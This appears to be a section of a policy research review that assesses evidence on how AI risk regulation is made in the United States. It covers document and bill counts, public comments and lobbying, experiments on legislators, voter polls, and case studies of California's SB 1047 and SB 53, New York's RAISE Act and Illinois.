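Hung and colleagues count proposals the same as statutes and do not report how many of the 684 documents became law. One document, a section of a flood-monitoring act enacted 664 days after it was proposed, creates a research fellowship and lists AI among its possible topics. It counts as much as a presidential order to every federal agency. Even a detailed passage is not evidence that anyone obeys or enforces it.

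The scoring itself may also be unreliable. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose the language model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is enough to spot a poor model, but too few documents to estimate how often a good one makes mistakes on each of 24 risks. Mistakes may be especially likely on competitive dynamics. Researchers instructed the model to count a document only if it treats the race as a danger, but many American documents discuss the race as something to win, and a model could confuse the two.

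### Other counts of documents, instruments and bills

The federal study grew out of a larger project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. The map classifies more than 1,000 documents from the same archive as of March 2026, including some from American states and other countries. In the map, system security, governance failure and unreliable performance are among the most covered risks, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks, power centralisation and environmental harm are among the least covered. These results match the federal ones but provide little independent confirmation, because most of the documents are the same and the same model scored them.

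An earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for readers to rely on that category's high coverage. The category has 267 mentions in the federal study and more detailed treatments than any other risk. The researchers have been spot-checking the results, and a systematic validation study was still under way when they described the current map.

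*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) covers fewer texts from a wider range of sources. Its 21 instruments include the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and companies' safety frameworks. Franklin scored each instrument against 29 risks, giving 0 for no mention of the risk, 1 for a mention only, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight areas and found that only 2% of the pairings of an instrument with an area earned a 3. Nearly all of these came from the AI Act and another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

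These scores are one author's judgement, although Franklin published the supporting excerpts so that others could challenge them. The average also measures gaps poorly, because any instrument with a narrow purpose lowers it. If each of the 21 instruments dealt perfectly with six risks, enforcement included, and ignored the other 23, the average would be 0.62, almost the same as Franklin's figure. Yet at least four strong instruments could cover every risk. Franklin's finding that 11 of the 29 risks receive almost no coverage from any instrument is better evidence of a gap, though some of these "risks" are really missing remedies, such as a procedure for coordinating countries in a crisis.

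Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 both for keeping AI systems under control and for security and conflict, while the AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. On economic risks, Anthropic's framework scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored 0. Franklin argues that companies write most about dangers they have a commercial reason to prevent and least about those they may contribute to, such as job losses and their own market power. Companies' promises therefore do little to fill the gap that federal documents leave on power centralisation. None of these promises scored a 3 for any risk, because no authority enforces them.

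Counting bills can also exaggerate how much governments are doing. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million bills from US state legislatures and confidently identified 3,124 as concerning AI. A language model, with human checks, classed 61.7% of these as regulatory, about a quarter as purely procedural, and the remaining roughly one in eight as promoting AI. A procedural bill sets up a task force, a study or a report and, unlike a process rule, puts no duty on companies.

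The 61.7% figure covers proposed bills, whether or not they passed. State legislators are evidently willing to propose duties as well as studies, but those duties may not address the dangers that worry experts most, since a regulatory bill may concern anything from election deepfakes to frontier models.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the 18 reports that AI committees in state governments had published with the research papers behind the catalogue of risks that the Delphi study also used. The reports and papers mention some risks about equally often, such as misinformation, which appears in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. But only 13% of the reports mention weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm, compared with 57% of the papers. None of the reports mentions AI that pursues its own goals, which appears in 48% of the papers.

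The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The papers were chosen because they list AI's risks, while many committees also had to look for ways to use AI in government or attract investment. States also have little responsibility for national defence. The reports, some from 2023 or earlier, are an unreliable guide to later laws. California's 2023 report is in the sample, and two years later the state passed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks.

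### How evidence reaches a regulator

Before a US federal agency issues a final rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments, and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Researchers can read the comments to see who is trying to inform regulators and what information they provide.

Many people suspect that AI companies use this process for regulatory capture, turning the rules to their own benefit. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described what she called "information capture", in which firms gain control by supplying more technical material than regulators or rival groups can handle. AI seems especially vulnerable to this because companies know far more about their models than governments do.

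If information capture worked through comments, businesses would probably cite more evidence than other commenters and rely more on their own research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested both expectations in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They found 13,698 comments in 40 dockets that ten federal agencies had opened on AI. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals, along with near-identical letters from organised campaigns and files without readable text. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

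A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length, allowing for differences between organisations and between dockets. They estimated that a business would cite about four sources in a comment of typical length. The table compares the other groups with that figure.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a typical-length comment | Compared with a business | Research articles, compared with a business |
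|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Business | 4.0 | – | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites, with 83% fewer citations to research articles and 94% fewer to legal sources. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience while their associations make the legal case. The low figure for businesses therefore understates how much industry as a whole cites legal sources.

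About half of businesses' comments cited something from their own organisation, and the researchers found no reliable difference between groups in how often they cited themselves. In this part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. This pattern does fit the suspicion of industry, but preprints are common in AI research and made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited. The business figure is also based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to investigate further.

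They conclude that little supports the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They also note the irony that businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation, although companies often call for "evidence-based" policy in the debate over how much evidence should come before a rule.

### What citation counts miss

A citation is only one way to supply evidence. A company that describes failures in its own systems, or explains why a proposed test wouldn't work, may cite nothing and still tell the regulator something nobody else knows. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who particularly valued data and technical recommendations. Wagner's idea of information capture concerns exactly this kind of material, so counting citations only partly tests it.

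Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out the total volume that a regulator has to read before a deadline. In the researchers' model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business that writes twice as much as a university would be expected to cite about as many sources.

Tran and colleagues borrow two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choices to a favoured policy, while an "honest broker" uses it to widen them. The researchers see businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cite many kinds of sources. Their data don't establish this, since a campaign group can cite court rulings, government reports and scientific papers that all support the same demand, and the researchers did not record what each comment asked for.

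They also could not measure influence, because many of the 40 dockets have no final rule to compare with the comments.

### Hearing a comment and acting on it

A commenter who appears in the official record of a federal rule may have had little influence on it. *Hearing, not heeding* (Love, 2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 on all kinds of subjects. Agencies publish the binding text of a rule alongside an explanation that discusses the comments. Love used software to track changes in the binding text separately, and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change to that text.

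Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect themselves in court, where a judge may strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. This may also be why trade associations cite so much law, since their comments can support a later lawsuit even if they fail to persuade the agency.

Some of the commenters in the two-thirds figure may have supported the draft as it stood, so agencies didn't necessarily ignore them all. The remaining third may overstate the influence of comments, since an agency could have changed the text for other reasons. Still, treating every citation as a sign of influence would greatly exaggerate the power of the groups that agencies cite most, including businesses.

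Narrower studies also suggest that commenting has limited influence. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared what letter-writing campaigns asked of the EPA with the changes it made to its proposed rules. On five aspects of a rule, such as which substances it covers and when it takes effect, 19% of the comments matched the changes completely and 54% did not match on any. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the US financial markets regulator between 2010 and 2022. The regulator responded more to better comments, but not more to comments from more powerful members.

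Tran and colleagues summarise studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. None of these studies is about AI. Together with Love's results, they suggest that businesses gain more from commenting than others do, but that most comments change little.

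### What comments cannot reveal about lobbying

Companies can try to influence a rule long before the public comment period opens. Agency staff often talk to firms while drafting a rule, and any request the agency accepts then will already be in the published proposal. The company may then submit a short, supportive comment with few or no citations, so in the data it would look like a minor participant.

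A company may also ask for different things in public and in private. Journalists and competitors can read its public comments, which gives it a reason to sound reasonable in them. What its lobbyists say in meetings is mostly confidential. American lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which subjects it raised, but not the arguments it made.

Much AI policy is made without a public comment stage. Congress can pass laws and the president can sign executive orders without one, and many of the 684 federal documents are one or the other. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

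A lobbyist's greatest success would be to keep an agency from ever proposing a rule, which would leave no docket to study. Tran and colleagues also included only dockets that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so their sample would miss any project that an agency dropped under company pressure after the comments came in.

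## Experiments and surveys on how lawmakers and voters respond to experts

Elected politicians, unlike federal agencies, have no duty to consider the evidence people send them. Tracking who reads it reveals little about its influence, because a legislator who opens a report on AI risks may already have been worried about them. Some researchers have therefore run experiments in which they randomly choose which politicians receive the evidence. If the politicians who receive it then behave differently from those who don't, by more than chance would explain, the evidence or the way it was delivered caused the difference.

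### Emails to more than 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on AI policy in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails offered expert information with fact sheets and others told a story, with each stressing either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A control email only described the think tank. According to Schiff and Schiff's summary, offices counted as engaged if they clicked on the material, registered for a webinar for legislators, or attended it.

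Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, a gap too small to show that stories work better. Both figures are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. If 5% did, expert information would add 14 offices per thousand, and if 20% did, it would add 56. Response rates can be fairly high in this kind of study. In *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, another experiment that tracked clicks, researchers emailed election candidates about climate change or schools. About 27% opened the report when the email highlighted statistics, according to Poliscidata.

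Clicking a link does not show that a legislator would vote for a bill. A click takes a second and requires no commitment, an assistant may make it, and some legislators may read about a proposal in order to oppose it. At best, the experiment shows how to get a little of a legislator's time, which is relevant to the agenda stage of lawmaking. It also did not test the effect of consensus, because it varied how AI policy was presented, not whether offices were told that experts agreed or disagreed.

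Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, and so did legislatures with more staff and money. Schiff and Schiff see the second result as a dilemma because the legislatures that most need outside information are the hardest to reach. The ethical emails drew as much engagement as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

### Briefings that changed positions and policy

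The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings affect which bills legislators cosponsor, or publicly sign on to support. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern US state who took an interest in military veterans. He prepared one-page reports on 16 real bills and briefed about 75 legislators in person, as he recounts in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). He picked four of the bills at random for each legislator and discussed them for about 15 minutes. Later he checked who had cosponsored each bill.

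In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report that nearly 10% of legislators cosponsored the average veterans' bill, and that a briefing raised the rate by about 5 percentage points. Legislators shared offices in pairs, and the information also spread between them. Zelizer estimates that the effect on an office mate was about 60% as large as on the legislator he briefed. He warns against expecting the same on contested issues, because veterans' bills are popular and obscure, and legislators know more about contested subjects.

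In a 2016 follow-up, Camp and colleagues tested whether the messenger matters by having a legislative staffer and a citizen advocate brief legislators with the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points after adjustment for differences between the bills, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. But the researchers assigned only 29 legislators to the staffer and 24 to the advocate. The staffer was also apparently Zelizer, who knew the material unusually well.

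In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed information to legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support. Each involved about 200 legislators, and none showed an effect. In the last one, no legislators tweeted, whether or not they had received the information, so it provides little evidence on whether expertise persuades. The 2016 comparison is more relevant to AI, where many people who understand the technology work for companies or campaign groups. A legislator may treat them as lobbyists even when they are right, and may listen more readily to an adviser on the legislature's own staff.

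*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) reports that state and local policymakers across the United States moved their beliefs and preferences towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. The survey presented established findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. This is encouraging, although a politician risks nothing by changing a survey answer. Experts also disagree more about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the findings in the survey.

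Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether learning about research changes what governments do. They randomly divided 1,818 Brazilian mayors into two groups and invited one group to a 45-minute session on research finding that tax reminder letters persuade more people to pay. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. When the researchers contacted the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session had raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. The average gain across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was just under 4 points.

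In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that participants would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials revised their beliefs toward the result, but about a quarter did not change their minds.

Reminder letters are cheap, and a mayor can introduce them without a long political fight. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models costs those companies money, needs a majority in a legislature and has organised opponents. The Brazilian trial therefore shows that research can change policy when ignorance is the main obstacle, but not how often that is the case for AI rules.

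### How AI becomes a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, when the parties had few established positions on AI. Of those surveyed, 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about how to regulate. Formal government regulation was the choice of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

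Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators responded, about 2%, and those interested in AI were probably overrepresented. About 43 respondents were Democrats, so any percentage for that group has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The large differences between the parties are believable, but the survey could easily have missed smaller ones.

Jacobson and colleagues traced how four AI measures became law in three states. In 2019 Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect how the software that courts use to judge which defendants they can safely release before trial works. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias, but the sponsor dropped that requirement after opponents disputed that such bias existed. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because the software threatened their business. The agreement between the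 parties therefore resulted partly from an industry protecting itself, and not only from shared concern about a risk.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that requires employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. Both are process rules, which generally need less agreement than bans, but the amendment shows that even a reporting requirement can divide legislators if it touches a subject on which their parties already disagree.

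Two votes in Colorado suggest that experts may influence AI legislation. In 2021, a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms divided civil rights and consumer groups from the insurance industry. No academics testified, and the legislature split along party lines. A year later, six academics testified for a bill limiting facial recognition in policing and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, and it won more Republican votes than the 2021 bill. The academics may have helped, since legislators of both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects. But the second bill also covered a different subject and faced much weaker industry opposition. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they would have missed any that party conflict defeated.

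They expect agreement to become rarer as AI companies coordinate their lobbying more and legislators move from disclosure to stricter rules. Early support from both parties may have been what they call a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one.

### Which warnings move voters

The 2023 statement on extinction, the best-known expert warning about AI, seems to be the least effective kind of warning for getting the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

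This method ranks messages against one another and has no control group, so a message in last place might still persuade people. Wording also affected the results, as one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw political action as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found a similar result on extinction in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, which does not show the percentage of people who would act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for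 AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but it takes little effort.

Both organisations want to help campaigners. The American test had four authors, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risks. The others work for a communications agency and a think tank. In their paper, they argue for concrete messages before presenting the test, so the result suited them. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab sought $52,750 for its research and promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent funders included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the craigslist Charitable Fund. Wanting to mobilise people gives neither group an obvious reason to want extinction to come last, and it came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries.

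Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They recommend starting with everyday worries, which they expect to create demand for broader rules. Neither test examined whether this happens. Voters who mobilise over jobs or water use may get retraining schemes or limits on data centres, but neither policy would stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

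### What voters say about mandatory rules

Voters can favour regulation without feeling mobilised. The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that tries to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, just over a week after the White House set up its voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how they chose between pairs of policies.

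| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Democrats and Republicans barely differed on some of the main questions. For example, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review before release. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

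The institute ran the poll itself, using volunteers from online panels, and some of the wording favoured regulation. For example, the option of mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal acts with users. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, so the majority looks real, but its size depends on how the question is asked.

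British polls have found similar views. Four in five adults want mandatory testing of AI products for harms before release, according to a survey commissioned by the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). In another poll, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*.

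### Low salience and the 2026 midterms

The US government chose a voluntary scheme even though most American voters seem to want required review. The usual explanation is low salience, meaning that voters hold a view on AI but care more about other issues. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that organised interests and officials largely decide policy on low-salience issues.

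A large majority can lose to a small minority that cares more. Suppose 1,000 voters hold the views in the June poll, so that 650 favour required review and 220 prefer a voluntary one. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs required review gains 13 votes and loses 22. A poll of policy preferences alone cannot measure how many people would change their vote.

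The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, provide a partial test. AI was more prominent than in earlier campaigns. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These themes resemble those that did well in the message tests. According to Transformer's post-election analysis, AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured safety rules did better than the industry's.

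The local ballot measures were far more decisive. Political Wire reports that CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres in ten states, and that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. This fits the low-salience explanation, since people choosing a member of Congress have to weigh AI against the cost of living and other issues, while people voting on a ballot measure decide a single question. Data centres also gave opponents a specific local target, and no such opposition formed around model testing.

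But the measures are weak evidence of demand for safer models, because opponents of data centres mostly complained about bills, water and pollution. In the June poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data centre without AI rules to one with AI safeguards. Some of the opposition may therefore be about AI, but the safeguards also included job protections such as retraining, so the drop does not show how many people were thinking of dangerous models.

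The new Congress does not take office until January 2027, and any strong bill would still need President Trump's signature. If Congress restricts data centres and children's chatbots but leaves the review of frontier models voluntary, the low salience of AI in general will no longer be enough to explain why that review is not mandatory, because voters would have made politicians act on the AI harms they notice in their own lives.

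## Case studies of rules that began with expert advice

When few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy, officials have more freedom to follow specialists, lobbyists or their own judgement. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas explained how specialists can gain influence through an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a wish to apply their knowledge to policy. Haas predicted that officials would turn to such a network when they could not foresee the results of their choices, and that its influence would last if its members gained government posts. In earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, he had found that the countries where such experts were most established in government supported pollution controls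 most strongly.

AI specialists fit the description only in part, because they disagree about the size of the risks and about how much evidence should come before a rule. But most agree that AI companies should disclose more. If Haas is right, expert advice on AI should lead to disclosure rules more easily than to bans or liability. We can test this roughly by comparing what experts advised with what officials kept in the laws of California, the European Union and China.

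### California: a bill, a veto and a second attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

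Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Several members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, as Casper and colleagues recount.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and insisted that any state law be based on "empirical evidence and science". He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

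In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe Newsom's complaint that the bill left out smaller models. Newsom had earlier worried that the bill would have a "chilling effect", and a broader bill would have met more opposition. The blogger suspected that the real reasons were concern for the industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. The law that Newsom signed a year later gives this suspicion some support, because it also covers only the largest models and ignores where people use them. But that law mostly requires disclosure, so a badly drawn threshold does less damage, and Newsom could have held the objection sincerely in 2024 and dropped it in 2025.

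### What the expert group advised

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop AI safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had published an article against SB 1047 that August and co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Casper and colleagues also criticised five researchers, including Li and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, for undisclosed industry ties in the 2024 article on evidence-based policy.

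The group consulted widely, which made it less likely that the choice of advisers would settle the result in advance. Reviewers of its draft included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent supporter of SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic of extinction-risk estimates. More than 60 people and organisations then sent comments. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It interpreted "evidence" more broadly than many opponents of SB 1047 had, counting simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. The report noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It also said that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In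 April 2025, for instance, OpenAI had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, early in 2025. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the vetoed bill and the group's advice with the final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

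| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Expert group's advice | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before release and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Disclose tests, risks and safeguards | Publish a safety framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessment; no set standard |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state could seek damages, and penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | No liability rule among its eight principles | No duty of care; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
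| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Independent assessment is "essential"; protect researchers who test models | None; disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users; start with a narrow set of harms | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
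| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider protecting contractors, and reports of dangers that break no law | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents; dangers that break no law count |

### How much of the advice survived

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the experts' report. The law's wording supports this, as its opening findings repeat several of the group's principles almost word for word. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year which developers the law should cover. The department must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. These considerations closely match the practical criteria that Bommasani and colleagues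 proposed for choosing a threshold.

The group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments" of transparency. The legislature copied this wording but left out third-party evaluations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. SB 53 also contains no legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

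The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of the audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, ended protections for contractors who report dangers, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving only the annual recommendations. Developers also don't have to publish their assessments of risks from models used internally and may send the state only confidential summaries.

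Some of these cuts contradicted the group's advice more than others. The narrower incident rule was partly in line with the report, since the experts had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms. But they had warned against relying on general features of a company, such as its size, because a small firm like China's DeepSeek can build an influential model, so the revenue threshold conflicted with their advice. They had also advised against using computing power alone, though they accepted it as a first filter. SB 53 uses 10²⁶ calculations to decide who is a frontier developer, then applies most of the demanding duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

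The penalties also became much smaller. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing for a model could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $30 million for a later one. The $1 million maximum in SB 53 is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties, and a far smaller share for the biggest.

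These changes only partly fit Haas's prediction. As it would suggest, disclosure survived and the duty of care, on which experts agreed less, did not. But the group had also clearly supported independent assessment, and the legislature still dropped it when industry objected.

### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators make it nearly identical to California's law. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan,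 calls this a "Sacramento effect", after California's capital.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no ban on release, and its penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, stricter than California's 15 days, and set up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers can already register, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

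Illinois adopted a form of the independent checking that experts in California had recommended and legislators there had dropped. Early in 2026, Illinois legislators were considering several frontier AI bills, at least one of which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor. In July the governor signed another bill, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

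The California report may have helped, but SB 1047 had also included audits, as had bills in Illinois and New York that Bommasani and colleagues described in June 2025. Legislators also learned directly from one another. Massachusetts has considered a bill that reproduces California's text, and in September 2026 the sponsors of frontier AI laws in different states published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*.

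### Lobbying, campaign money and federal override

Industry was divided over SB 53, as it had been over SB 1047. Anthropic supported it, alongside labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly committee's list of concessions is unusually direct evidence of influence, because it links particular changes to the opposition. It does not show which organisation won which change, or whether the bill would have failed without the concessions.

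Companies and investors then moved from lobbying to elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began with more than $100 million. Its first target, chosen in November, was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

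Hochul weakened the RAISE Act a month after the campaign against Bores began, but the timing alone does not prove that campaign spending had an effect. California had also already enacted a law that she could follow, and at least one leading developer supported it. The spending may do more to discourage other legislators from proposing bills, which would leave little record.

Some opponents have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

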